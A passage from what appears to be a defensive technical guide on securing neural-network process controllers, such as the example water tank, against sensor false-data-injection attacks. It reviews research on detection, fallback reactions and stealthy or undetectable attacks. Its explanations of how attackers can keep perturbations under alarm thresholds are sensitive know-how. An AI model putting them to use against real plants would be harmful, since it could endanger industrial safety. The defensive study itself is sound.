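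The mismatch may be harmless in some plants. *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that a policy trained without sensor noise was, unexpectedly, slightly more robust to noise than policies trained with it.

All these experiments used random noise, so an owner who adds a filter to an existing policy should also test the two together in the simulator with slow, one-sided errors.

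### Learned denoisers and observers

A neural network can also learn to estimate the approximate true readings from altered ones. This is useful if the owner has no good process model, but the result depends on which perturbations were in the training data.

An early example, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Gupta and Yang, 2018), kept a trained policy fixed and placed a learned observer in front of it. The policy balanced a pole on a moving cart using five measurements, of which the adversary could alter only the sine of the pole's angle. The observer and the adversary trained against each other, so the adversary could adapt to the observer. The observer's reward was the policy's performance, so it didn't have to recover the exact state as long as the policy took the right action.

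Gupta and Yang limited the perturbation to 2, 4 or 8 times the normal standard deviation of the sine (roughly 0.9, 1.8 or 3.6 degrees). When the policy had no observer, the adversary learned to make the pole fall even at the smallest limit. With an observer, the policy usually regained nearly its full reward when perturbations were small, but the method failed when they were large. The observer also had four correct measurements it could use to correct the false one. If the adversary had controlled all five, the observer would have had no reliable measurements.

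*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses two neural networks, a detector and a denoiser. The detector is trained to reproduce normal sequences of readings, and it raises an alarm when its output differs too much from its input. The denoiser replaces the reading with an estimate of the true one only after an alarm. To train the denoiser, the researchers altered recorded normal readings with two known attack methods, so they did not have to run a robot under attack.

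They tested ten existing policies on five simulated robots:

- Without an attack, the policies kept 91 to 100% of their reward.
- Under one attack, a walking robot's reward was 187 without the defence and 4,772 with it.
- Compared with adversarial training, the average reward under attack was higher for six of the ten policies, and the worst-case reward was higher for five.

The worst detector flagged 5% of normal readings as false. In the tank, that rate would produce 432 false alarms a day, too many for an operator to investigate, but here a false alarm only triggers the denoiser.

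In these tests the attacker did not know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues then gave the attacker access to both networks. The largest further loss was 28%, for a four-legged robot whose reward had already fallen to 3,516 under the uninformed version of the same attack. However, the informed attacker did less damage than the uninformed one in 23 of 40 tests. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the networks and to the difficulty of fooling the detector and the policy at once. But an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so it is more likely that their search missed the strongest attacks, and the worst-case further loss may be well above 28%.

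In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) passed altered readings through three simple filters and gave a fixed driving policy the average of their outputs. In a simulated highway test, the attack raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Each filter alone reduced it to about 0.25, and averaging all three reduced it to 0.09. The attack computed its perturbations using only the policy, without the filters, so these preliminary results don't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who knows the filters.

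### ARMOR and slow drift

Slow perturbations are the hardest case for an ordinary filter, and *ARMOR* is one of the few learned designs with a separate test for them. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, trained a drone controller in two stages:

1. A "teacher" network received the sensor data together with facts that only a simulator can provide: which sensor was under attack, how large the false bias was and how long it lasted. It compressed all this into 20 numbers that represent the drone's state, and the policy learned to fly from those numbers.
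2. A "student" network learned to produce the same 20 numbers, and the same actions, from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone. In flight, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays the same.

The policy learns using a state estimate from the start. Without attacks, it performed as well as a controller that used the sensor data directly. Dash and colleagues compared it with adversarial training and with a hybrid of reinforcement learning and a conventional stabilising controller. They counted a mission as successful if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal.

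| Test | Hybrid | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, attacks on each of five sensors | 30–62% | 78–92% | 83–94% |
| Success, slow GPS drift | 58.5% | 63.2% | 80.7% |
| Crashes, slow GPS drift | 22% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Average position error, slow GPS drift | 9.1 m | 7.4 m | 3.2 m |
| Success, trained on GPS attacks and tested on the gyroscope | not tested | 0% | 60% |
| Success, trained on gyroscope attacks and tested on GPS | not tested | 5% | 70% |

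*ARMOR* was only slightly better than adversarial training against the main set of attacks, but it needed about half as much training. Its advantage was much larger under slow drift and against attacks that were not in its training. Slow drift was still its weak point, with a position error of 3.2 metres, compared with 0.1 metres in the main GPS test.

The false biases followed preset patterns, such as a steady ramp or a series of steps, and no attacker adapted them to the student network. All the results come from one simulated drone. The student can detect a false GPS drift because it conflicts with readings from the drone's other sensors that respond to movement. A controller could not make this comparison in a plant with a single level sensor and no flow meters, however long its history of readings.

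### The price of a more robust estimate

An owner can make an estimate less sensitive to perturbations by lowering the gain, but this makes it less accurate in normal operation. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, worked out this trade-off for estimators that are weighted sums of past readings. Their adversary knows the estimator, the true state and the noise, and can add any perturbation whose total size is at most ε. (The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all readings.) For a single quantity such as the tank's level, the worst possible error is:

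ordinary error + ε × ‖L‖

Here ‖L‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the tank, with ε set to 10 mm, the calculation gives:

| Gain | Ordinary error, standard deviation | Largest shift the perturbation adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 0.10 | 1.6 mm | 2.3 mm |
| 0.21 | 1.4 mm | 3.4 mm |
| 1 (raw reading) | 3.0 mm | 10 mm |

Replacing the raw reading with the Kalman filter's estimate reduces both the worst shift and the ordinary error. Lowering the gain below 0.21 makes the controller more robust but less accurate. A gain of 0.10 cuts the worst shift by a third and raises the ordinary error by only 0.2 mm. The owner can get this gain by setting the filter's sensor noise to 6.7 mm instead of the true 3 mm.

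The formula limits the total size of the perturbation over the whole record, whereas a plant's threshold limits each residual separately. An attacker can therefore keep up a small bias for hours, and almost all of it eventually enters the estimate at any gain in the table. A lower gain also requires a more accurate process model, as the earlier comparison of gains showed.

The trade-off is worse when the readings depend only weakly on the state, because the estimator has to amplify small differences between readings and amplifies perturbations along with them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They also tried a small neural network as the estimator. It had roughly the same trade-off as the linear estimator, even though their method probably underestimated the damage an adversary could do to the network. A better sensor arrangement therefore seems more promising than a more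 flexible estimator, at least for linear plants.

They also compared four filters under what they call sensor drift. The ordinary Kalman filter was best without drift, and the one designed for an adversary was best with it. But this "drift" rose and fell once every ten samples, which would be once every 100 seconds in the tank. The ordinary filter already reduces an oscillation that fast to about a third of its size, so the comparison provides little evidence about a lasting bias.

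In 2023, the same group extended the analysis from estimation to control. The performance lost by making a controller robust also depends on how strongly its actions can move the plant, and the group's simulations showed that weak sensing and weak actuation make each other's effects worse. If the tank had both a noisy level sensor and an undersized pump, improving either one would reduce this loss. The theory covers linear controllers, so the owner of a neural policy would have to measure the loss by running the policy in simulation at several filter gains, with and without perturbations.

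## What the controller does after a failed check

When a check fails, the policy still has to set the pump at the next sample using readings that may be false. A plant owner can prepare six reactions, ranging from a warning to a shutdown. The times below are for the example tank.

| Reaction | What it needs | How long it stays safe | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn and continue | only the alarm | as little as 60 seconds | an operator's time |
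| Drop the suspect sensor | knowledge of which sensor is false | indefinitely, if enough correct sensors remain | a slightly less accurate estimate |
| Run on model prediction alone | a correct starting level and correct flow meters | about 84 minutes | a growing error in the level |
| Switch to a simpler controller | a reading the attacker can't alter | as long as that reading is correct | lower efficiency |
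| Hand over to an operator | a trained person and a manual measurement | as long as the operator can keep up | labour and a risk of mistakes |
| Shut down | a separate sensor and valve | indefinitely, if the stopped plant is safe | lost production and a restart |

Most of these reactions come from fault-tolerant control, which keeps a plant running after equipment breaks. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) observe in *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* that designs for surviving attacks are mostly updates of those older methods. But unlike a broken sensor, which sets off the alarm at a random moment, an attacker can set it off when the reaction will do the most harm.

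### Warning and continuing

An operator needs about ten minutes to respond, so the controller can safely continue after a failed check only if harm takes longer than that to develop. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) simulated a chemical reactor in which a false low pressure reading took about 20 hours to push the true pressure past its safe limit, so warning the operator would be enough.

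Sounding an alarm isn't enough to protect the tank. Once the alarm has sounded, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the perturbation small. A very low reading of the water level can make the policy stop the pump, and the water then reaches the rim in 60 seconds.

### Dropping the suspect sensor

If the owner knows which sensor is giving false readings, the estimator can ignore it. With three level sensors, ignoring one makes the estimate a tenth of a millimetre less accurate. The remaining two can still reveal another false reading, but not which of them it came from, so the next alarm requires a stronger reaction.

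Finding the false sensor is harder when each one contributes to several quantities. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, studied this with a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart. A wheel encoder measured the cart's position and speed, a camera measured its position and the pole's angle, and an inertial sensor measured the cart's acceleration and the pole's rotation. A CUSUM test raised separate alarms for position, speed, angle and rotation. Their method works in four steps:

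1. It converts the pattern of alarms into a probability that each sensor is under attack. Alarms on position and speed alone, for example, point to the encoder, which contributes to both.
2. If a probability is close to even (between 0.50 and 0.59 in the best version), it probes that sensor. It pushes the cart with the force that makes the predictions with and without the sensor differ most.
3. It compares the next reading with both predictions and updates the probability.
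4. It drops the sensors it considers false and recomputes the state estimate from stored readings without them.

Andersson and Dán compared this method with five others: no defence, three filters that gave suspicious readings less weight, and one that replaced all sensor readings with predictions after an alarm. The last had an unfair advantage because the simulation signalled when the attack was over. They ran each scenario 50 times for ten simulated seconds and counted a run as a failure if the pole fell.

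| Attack | Timing | Failures of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | none |
| Encoder | half a second | some methods did not fail |
| Encoder | longer | every run |
| Encoder and inertial sensor | seconds 3 to 6 and 4 to 7 | every run |
| Encoder, inertial sensor, then camera | seconds 3 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 7 | every run |

The new method failed significantly less often in every attack scenario and never failed without an attack. Probing helped most when the attack affected several sensors. When the attack on the encoder ended at second 6, a version without probing kept treating the encoder's readings as false because the inertial sensor was still raising alarms. The version with probing detected sooner that the encoder was working again.

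The results are strong evidence against relying on prediction for an unstable machine. They are weaker evidence for the new method, because the tests used a conventional controller and false readings with constant offsets that were not designed to evade the detector. Probing also requires a plant in which the effect of a command depends on the state. It would not work in the tank, where a given change in pump speed has the same effect at any water level.

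### Running on prediction alone

If the tank has only one level sensor and its reading fails the check, the process model can supply the level instead. The estimator makes its usual prediction and skips the correction. The error in the estimate then follows:

error(k+1) = A × error(k) + w(k)

In the tank A is 1, so old errors never fade, and a constant flow-meter error soon outgrows the random noise.

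| Time without the level sensor | Uncertainty from flow-meter noise (standard deviation) | Error from a constant 0.1 litres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.7 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 10 minutes | 5.5 mm | 30 mm |
| 1 hour | 13 mm | 180 mm |
| 100 minutes | 17 mm | 300 mm, at the rim |

The policy keeps the predicted level at its target, so the true level drifts from the target by the size of the prediction error. If the owner allows for the constant error plus three standard deviations of noise, the margin lasts about 84 minutes. Calibrating the meters to 0.02 litres a second would extend this to more than five and a half hours. Lowering the target level by 150 mm as soon as the alarm sounds would alone extend it to a little over two hours, without new equipment. If the outflow meter is also suspect and the model has to use the commanded pump speed, a constant flow error of 0.5 litres a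 second uses up the margin in 20 minutes.

If a slow attack had shifted the estimate by 50 mm before the alarm, a prediction that starts from that estimate keeps the error. The owner can instead restart from an estimate made before the attack and replay the stored flow readings, as Andersson and Dán do with their stored data. Going back an hour adds the uncertainty in the third row of the table, so it is worthwhile only if the attack may have shifted the estimate by more than that.

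The safe time is very different in other plants. In a tank that drains by gravity, a higher level pushes out more water, so A is slightly below 1 and old errors fade. With A at 0.99, a constant error of 0.5 mm per sample levels off at 50 mm, and the plant could run on prediction indefinitely. In an unstable plant, such as the pole on the cart, A is above 1 and old errors grow. With A at 1.1, the same 0.5 mm error per sample would reach 300 mm in about seven minutes.

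The chemical reactor was a much easier case. When the alarm statistic for a sensor crossed its threshold, Cárdenas and colleagues replaced that sensor's reading with the prediction of a linear model. In one attack, the controller received half the true pressure. Without the replacement, the pressure reached the reactor's limit of 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2 of the simulation. When the system could replace the reading, it detected the attack at hour 10.7 and kept the pressure safe. They regard the replacement as a temporary measure until a person responds, which they think could take a couple of hours. They also note that this reactor follows its linear model very closely and that many plants do not.

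### A simpler controller

*CyFence* (2025) describes a plant with two controllers. The complex one normally runs the process and receives updates. The simple one is built so that attackers can't reach it, and it takes over only for recovery. Recovery is easiest when the safe action is always the same, such as stopping a car. For complex systems such as cooperative robots, where the best action varies, *CyFence* proposes shutting the system down.

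For the tank, the simple controller could be two float switches, one to run the pump at full speed when the water is high and one to stop it when the water is low. They would waste electricity, but an engineer can verify them by hand. They must have their own connection to the pump. The on/off rule in the pH experiment showed that a simple controller is no safer than the policy if it acts on the same false reading.

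CISA recommends failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. It also advises owners to set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. The guidance is voluntary and gives no numerical thresholds, so the owner has to derive them from the plant. For the tank, a sensible rule would be to leave prediction mode after 60 minutes, well before the 84 minutes run out.

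The controller also needs a rule for when to return to the policy. If the policy resumes as soon as the residual looks normal, an attacker can make the plant switch back and forth. Requiring a manual level measurement before the policy resumes prevents this.

### Handing over to an operator

CISA warns that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests using safety thresholds and alternative sensors to bring in a person at defined points. It also advises owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs, which would let the tank's operator see what level reading the policy received and how it responded.

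An operator who takes over with the same false reading on the screen has no better information than the policy had. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. A dipstick is enough to check the level in the tank. Practice also matters because people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Handing over during a false alarm gives operators useful practice when the plant is stable, but adds to their workload during a disturbance.

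CISA also wants safety and incident-response procedures to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI, and vendor contracts to let the operator disable AI features under stated conditions. An operator who has to call the supplier to switch off the learned policy won't be able to do so within ten minutes.

The tank can overflow in one minute, so the inflow has to be slowed before a person takes over. The owner could set the inlet to throttle automatically until inflow and outflow differ by at most 0.5 litres a second. The tank would then take at least 20 minutes to overflow, which is long enough for somebody to measure the level.

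### Shutting down

An independent safety system has its own sensor, logic and valve, so it works even if the attacker controls every reading the policy receives. The owner can calculate where to put the sensor. At full inflow with the outlet shut, the water rises 5 mm a second. If the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, a high-level switch has to sit at least 100 mm below the rim.

A false alarm is most disruptive when the controller reacts by shutting down the plant, because production stops and the plant has to restart, and the process model is least accurate during start-up. In some plants, stopping is also dangerous. A water utility that shuts off its pumps may lose pressure in the pipes, and a grid operator who disconnects a power station shifts its load to others. These plants need a reduced mode of operation as the last resort instead of a shutdown.

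### Attacks that provoke the reaction

Any large perturbation sets off the alarm, so an attacker can also trigger it deliberately to exploit the plant's response. The simplest aim is to stop production. A more dangerous one is to make the plant discard a sensor that is reading correctly.

Suppose an attacker makes the tank's outflow meter read 2 litres a second too high. The model predicts a falling level, the level sensor correctly shows that the water hasn't fallen, and the alarm sounds at the second sample. If the controller automatically drops the level sensor and relies on the flow meters, the policy slows the pump to match the false reading and the tank overflows about five minutes later. With the level sensor still in use, an attacker who stayed under the threshold could have shifted the estimate by only 7.9 mm.

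Cárdenas and colleagues' design rule is that the reaction to a false alarm must never make the plant unsafe, although they derived it from accidental false alarms. They tested their reactor against this rule in 1,000 attack-free simulations of 40 hours each. The original thresholds produced no false alarms, and cutting them to a tenth produced 220. The highest pressure after a false alarm was 2,794 kPa (their text gives 2,779), compared with 2,757 kPa in the runs without false alarms and a limit of 3,000 kPa.

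Those alarms came from noise during steady operation. An attacker could wait for peak demand or a start-up, repeat the alarm as soon as the operator clears it, or trigger it on ten tanks at once. The owner should therefore simulate each reaction from every permitted operating condition and with several units reacting together. The simulations should also repeat the reaction, because one that is harmless once a month may be harmful if it happens six times in an hour.

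When two instruments disagree and nobody knows which is wrong, the safest command is one that is acceptable in both cases. Andersson and Dán follow this rule when probing, using only forces predicted to keep the cart and pole safe whether or not the suspect sensor is false. In the tank, the level sensor and the flow meters give two possible levels, which move apart by 10 mm per sample if the outflow meter is off by 2 litres a second. If the water can also fall 300 mm without harm, the safe range is 600 mm, and a suitable pump speed can keep both possible levels inside it for about ten minutes. After that, no command is safe in both cases, so someone has to measure the level before then.

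### Limits on commands

Unlike the reactions described so far, limits on commands work without an alarm. Michael Hoffman of SANS recommends checking setpoints (target values) from an AI against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with an operator's input. According to Help Net Security, he would also reject any value the equipment can't handle, limit how fast values can change, flag unusual values and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

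A fixed limit still holds when a false reading has passed every input check, because it tests the command and uses no reading. However low the reported level is, it can't change the minimum pump speed. For the tank, with 10 litres a second flowing in, the worst command that each limit allows fills the margin in these times:

| Limit on the pump | Time until the water reaches the rim |
|---|---|
| None | 1 minute |
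| Speed changes by at most 5 points per sample | 2.5 minutes |
| Outflow never below 8 litres a second | 5 minutes |
| Both | just over 5 minutes |
| Outflow never below 9.5 litres a second | 20 minutes |

Tighter limits give more time but leave the policy less room to respond to real changes. For example, if the inflow drops to 6 litres a second and the outflow can't go below 8, the tank loses 10 mm per sample. A cap on changes also slows recovery from a mistake. If overflow is the main danger, the owner can let the pump speed up freely and cap only how fast it slows down.

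Limits that depend on the state estimate are more flexible, but false readings can defeat them. A safety filter, for example, overrides any command that it predicts would take the plant out of its safe range. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, show in a simulation that a sensor attack can disable such a filter by causing a larger estimation error than the filter allows for. They also prove that when the attacker controls all sensors and stays under the threshold, the error is guaranteed to stay bounded only if the plant settles by itself. The tank does not, so the owner should keep the fixed minimum pump speed even if they add a safety filter.

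Commands that stay within the limits can still do a great deal of harm. A dosing pump running at its normal rate can add too much acid if it runs too long. A separate cap on the total dose per hour would prevent this. The policy can also waste energy or wear out a valve with constant small movements. A sequence of permitted changes may disturb the process enough to trip the safety system. Help Net Security lists such a trip among the possible results of a compromised AI connection.

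The tank's policy issues 8,640 ordinary commands a day, too many for a person to approve each one. Human approval is practical for rare changes, such as setting a new target level, widening a command limit or disabling a check. Before approving a higher target, the person should measure the water by hand, since a false reading may be why the change looks necessary.

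## Attackers who know the process model

Most of these reactions start only after a check has failed. An attacker who knows the process model, the check and its threshold can choose false readings that always pass. The harm this allows depends mostly on how the plant behaves without control and on which sensors the attacker can't alter.

### Undetectable and stealthy attacks

A stealthy attack keeps the test statistic below the threshold but still changes the residual, so a better test might catch it. An undetectable attack produces readings that the plant could also produce without an attack, so no test on those readings can catch it.

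Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the exact condition for linear plants. Let y(x, a, k) be the readings at step k if the plant starts in state x and the attacker adds the signal a. The attack is undetectable if two starting states x₁ and x₂ exist such that, at every step:

y(x₁, a, k) = y(x₂, 0, k)

The left side gives the readings under attack, and the right side gives the readings of an attack-free plant that started in a different state. Because effects add up in a linear plant, the owner can check this by asking whether an attack and some nonzero starting state could together produce readings of exactly zero at every step. The process model and the list of sensors and actuators the attacker can reach determine the answer.

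If the example tank's level sensor has read 50 mm low since before the check was switched on, its readings are identical to those of a tank that started 50 mm lower, so the check never finds the error. If an attacker introduces the same error during operation, the residual jumps, because the state estimate already reflects correct readings. To avoid this jump, the attacker also has to alter a flow meter so that the false flow readings account for the false change in level.

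The grid attack a = Hc meets this condition only for a test that uses one set of readings at a time. A test that also uses the process model is much harder to evade, because each set of false readings must follow from the previous one. Even so, Pasqualetti and colleagues designed undetectable attacks for models of two power grids and a municipal water network. The attack on the water network hid the theft of water from a reservoir.

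They also prove that a secret test signal doesn't help against the worst attacks. Suppose the tank's owner varies the pump speed slightly at random and checks that the level responds. An attacker who subtracts 50 mm from each true reading passes the response on unchanged. The signal does expose a replay attack, because old recordings don't contain the new variations.

Noise can only help the attacker. An attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and some attacks that would be obvious in a noise-free plant can be mistaken for noise.

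### When the error can grow without limit

An attacker who alters only the tank's level reading leaves a trace, but can still raise the true level to the rim in 24 minutes under the stateless test or 71 minutes under CUSUM. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, worked out which linear plants have this weakness. If the attacker can alter only sensors, the error in the state estimate can grow without limit when the plant has a mode that meets these conditions:

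- The mode doesn't fade by itself. In each step the plant multiplies it by a factor λ, an eigenvalue of A, whose size is at least 1.
- Only sensors that the attacker controls respond to the mode.
- The false readings can move the estimate along the mode.

A mode with λ above 1 is unstable. A mode with λ equal to 1, such as the tank's level, is integrating, so it keeps whatever is added to it.

These conditions don't depend on the alarm threshold. If an attacker shifts the tank's residual by 1 mm, less than a third of its standard deviation, the estimate moves by 0.21 mm per sample and uses up the margin in about four hours. A tighter threshold therefore slows the attack without limiting the final error.

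A trusted sensor, one the attacker can't alter, limits how far the attacker can move the model's prediction from the truth without an alarm. Suppose the owner adds a trusted second level sensor. Apart from noise, its residual is the difference between the true level and the predicted level, so a 10 mm threshold triggers an alarm when the two differ by more than 10 mm. This holds even if the attacker controls everything else in the mass balance.

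| Readings the attacker alters | Trace in the residual | Largest error in the estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Level | small, under the threshold | unlimited |
| Level and outflow | none | unlimited |
| Outflow | under the threshold | 7.9 mm |
| First level sensor and both flow meters, with a trusted second level sensor | under the threshold | about 10 mm |

(The limits leave out noise.)

The trusted sensor has to measure the right quantity. Sui and colleagues simulated a system in which one state variable behaves like a speed and the other like a position, with a sensor on each. Trusting the position sensor kept the error bounded, but trusting only the speed sensor did not, because a constant error in position doesn't change the speed. Likewise, trusted flow meters can't replace a trusted level sensor on the tank.

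If a plant doesn't have this weakness, the error is at most a constant times the largest change the attack causes in the residual. The constant depends on the plant, the estimator and the attacker's access. Halving the tolerated change halves the bound, so a tighter threshold helps more here than on the tank. Sui and colleagues also computed the bound for a simplified Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, with eight state variables and ten sensors. Their attacker disturbed one state variable and altered two readings by the same amount, so the example doesn't show how much error an attacker with wider access could cause.

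If every sensor is false, only a plant that settles by itself has a guaranteed bound, as Stafström and colleagues proved in 2026.

### The region a stealthy attacker can reach

A bounded error can still be large enough to cause an accident. The owner therefore needs the reachable set, which contains every state a stealthy attacker could push the plant into.

The error an attacker can cause is easy to calculate for a single variable. In the gravity-drained tank, A is 0.99, so 1% of any excess level disappears per sample. An attacker who holds the residual at 10 mm adds about 2 mm of error per sample. The error stops growing at 200 mm, where 1% of it equals the 2 mm added. Random disturbances add variation with a standard deviation of about 5 mm, so the true level should stay within roughly 215 mm of its target, safely below the rim at 300 mm. Under CUSUM, which permits a lasting residual of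 only 3.4 mm, the attack would cause an error of about 70 mm.

With several variables, the exact region is usually too complicated to compute. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is certain to contain it. They assume that the attacker controls all the sensors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the next estimation error in terms of the present one: e(k+1) = Ae(k) − Lr(k) + w(k). The attacker chooses the residual r(k).
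2. Limit the residual to values that pass the chi-squared test, and the process noise w(k) to a size it rarely exceeds.
3. Find a matrix P such that an error inside the ellipsoid eᵀPe ≤ 1 stays inside at the next step, whatever permitted residual and noise occur.
4. Among these ellipsoids, choose the one with the smallest volume.

Standard optimisation software can solve this. The owner then centres the ellipsoid on the state estimate x̂ and compares it with the unsafe region. If the plant is unsafe when cᵀx reaches b, for example when the level reaches the rim, the ellipsoid stays clear as long as:

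cᵀx̂ + √(cᵀP⁻¹c) < b

The square root is the distance that the ellipsoid extends from the estimate towards the limit.

An outer ellipsoid is cautious, sometimes far too cautious. For the gravity-drained tank it gives more than 400 mm, because it assumes the noise can push in the worst direction at every step. The owner would conclude that the tank could overflow, although the more realistic figure is 215 mm. An ellipsoid clear of the unsafe region is good evidence of safety, but an overlap only means that the owner needs a more exact calculation. The linear programs that Anand and colleagues reviewed in 2025 can provide one for an attack of a chosen length.

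Accepting more false alarms shrinks the ellipsoid, but the reduction is small relative to the increase in alarms. In a two-variable example by Murguia and Ruths, the printed thresholds imply that raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 20% of samples shrinks the ellipsoid to a little more than half its width. Part of this reduction comes from leaving out more of the noise. They also shrank the ellipsoid by choosing a much lower estimator gain that still met their limit on noise in the residual.

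The bound doesn't hold against an attacker who hides very large perturbations among the usual false alarms. To limit these perturbations, Murguia and Ruths suggest also monitoring the mean and covariance of the residuals. At a 5% alarm rate, this would keep 96% of the residuals within 5 standard deviations, a much looser limit than the test's own threshold of about 2.

### Stealth against every possible test

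In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) examine whether an attack could escape every test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Their theory also covers neural policies that turn camera images and sensor readings directly into control actions.

A test's advantage is the probability of an alarm under attack minus the probability of a false alarm. A test that raises alarms at random has an advantage of zero. An attack is ε-stealthy if no test has an advantage greater than ε.

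To find ε without listing every test, they compare two probability distributions, one for the record of readings under attack and one for the record without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how different these are, and is zero if they are identical. For any test:

advantage ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

If D is 0.01, for example, the best test is at most 10 percentage points more likely to raise an alarm during an attack than without one. D covers all the data recorded since the attack began, so collecting data for longer doesn't help if D stays small.

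The same idea shows how slowly an attacker would have to fill the original tank to escape every test. The table assumes Gaussian noise, exact flow meters and a constant shift in the residual. The last column is for an ideal test designed to detect that exact shift.

| Time to use up the margin | Shift in the residual | Advantage of the best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 10 mm | almost 100 percentage points |
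| 1 day | 0.17 mm | 98 points |
| 10 days | 0.017 mm | 53 points |
| 100 days | 0.0017 mm | 18 points |

With perfect flow meters, an attacker would need months rather than minutes. But if a meter can drift by 0.1 litres a second, an attacker can imitate that drift, and the limit is again the 100 minutes found for the mass balance. Calibrating the flow meters would therefore help this owner more than any improvement in the statistics.

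### Why a good controller can hide an attack

Khazraei and colleagues analyse an attack that feeds the controller readings from a fictitious plant. The true state is the fictitious state plus a gap. The controller steers the fictitious plant as usual, so the readings look normal, but the gap develops as the plant would without control.

This is why plants that diverge quickly without control are in more danger. The first two rows below use the values from their case studies, and the last two are for the tanks.

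| Plant | What an initial gap does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Upright pendulum | grows about 36-fold per second at small angles | 0.001 radians becomes 1 radian in about 2 seconds |
| Car at 25 metres a second | a heading error of 0.001 radians stays constant | the car drifts 1 metre in 40 seconds |
| Tank with a pump | stays the same | the attacker has to keep adding to it |
| Gravity-drained tank | shrinks by 1% per sample | the attacker has to keep replacing it |

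Fast divergence also makes the attack more likely to succeed, because a rare burst of noise has less time to disrupt the calculation before the plant reaches the unsafe region.

When the attack begins, the state of the fictitious plant differs slightly from what the real plant's would have been, which leaves a trace in the record. The controller removes this difference as it would an ordinary disturbance, so a controller that stabilises the plant faster leaves less evidence of the attack.

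For a linear plant with a linear controller, the choice of controller doesn't affect whether such an attack exists. It does matter for neural policies, which are usually nonlinear. But a sluggish policy would be a poor defense because it would also respond badly to real disturbances. Khazraei and colleagues similarly note that a less accurate image network in a camera-based system could make the attack harder to hide, but would worsen everyday control of the plant.

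The attacker needs an accurate model of how the plant behaves without control, but not the noise statistics. The attacker doesn't need to know the current state of a linear plant either, but if the plant is nonlinear, a good estimate of its state makes the attack much harder to detect. Without that estimate, the guarantee of stealth weakens as the intended damage grows.

Access is the harder requirement, because the attacker has to alter every reading that responds to the gap and make all the false readings agree with one another. If the controller uses a camera, the attacker has to alter the images too. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that physical tricks such as shining lasers at a sensor would be enough, so they assume that the attacker gets into the camera's software or its connection to the controller.

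### The pendulum and the car

The first case study was a simulated pendulum balanced upright. A policy trained by reinforcement learning set the torque from camera images and the measured rotation speed. A second neural network, trained on 500 images, estimated the angle for a chi-squared test. The attack pushed the pendulum into the unsafe region while the residual looked the same as in normal operation. The attack worked even when the attacker had no estimate of the current state.

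The second was a car travelling at 25 metres a second, which a similar policy kept in its lane. Khazraei and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and set both a chi-squared and a CUSUM test to give false alarms in 5% of samples. The attack forced the car out of its lane without making either test raise alarms more often. At 100 samples a second, a 5% rate gives five false alarms a second, so the attack went undetected by tests far more sensitive than any operator could tolerate.

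The paper states that its main theorem covers the pendulum, but with the printed values it doesn't, so these simulations support the theory less well than they seem to. The theorem requires the nonlinearity of the plant and policy to be small compared with a measure of how quickly the controller stabilises the plant. For the pendulum, that measure is 0.057, but the plant alone contributes at least 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066 to the nonlinearity.

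The car's limit is 0.032, and the paper reports a value of 0.0106, but multiplying the printed constants gives about 0.03, just under the limit. One of those constants, 0.556, is identical to the pendulum's and is probably a copying mistake. The car's equations give about 0.18 for that constant, which brings the product close to 0.01, and the condition holds.

Even so, the guarantee for the car is weak. The paper's formula and values give an ε of about 0.92 at best, which rules out only a nearly perfect test. An attacker who started with a gap one tenth as large would get an ε of about 0.14, but the car would then take 400 seconds to drift a metre. The experiment is good evidence that two common tests miss this attack, but it doesn't show whether a better test could catch it.

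A plant that fails the theorem's conditions may still be vulnerable, because the conditions are sufficient for an attack to exist but not necessary. Khazraei and colleagues expect plants that are stable without control to be safer, but leave the formal analysis to later work.

### Warnings based on proximity to danger

All these attacks become much harder if the attacker can't reach one well-chosen sensor. For the pendulum, a separately wired angle sensor would show the fall immediately. If the owner can't add such a sensor, the plant's position can still show when an attack would be most dangerous.

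Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, start from a simulated reactor in which an attacker slowly lowers the reported liquid level. The controller adds liquid to compensate, and the reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins without triggering an alarm from the chi-squared test. Checking how close the reported level is to the rim wouldn't help, because the reported level is false.

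Their system instead asks where the plant could be if a stealthy attack were already under way:

1. Before operation, it computes the ellipsoid of possible estimation errors by the method of Murguia and Ruths.
2. During operation, it predicts the state for a number of steps ahead and centres the ellipsoid on each prediction.
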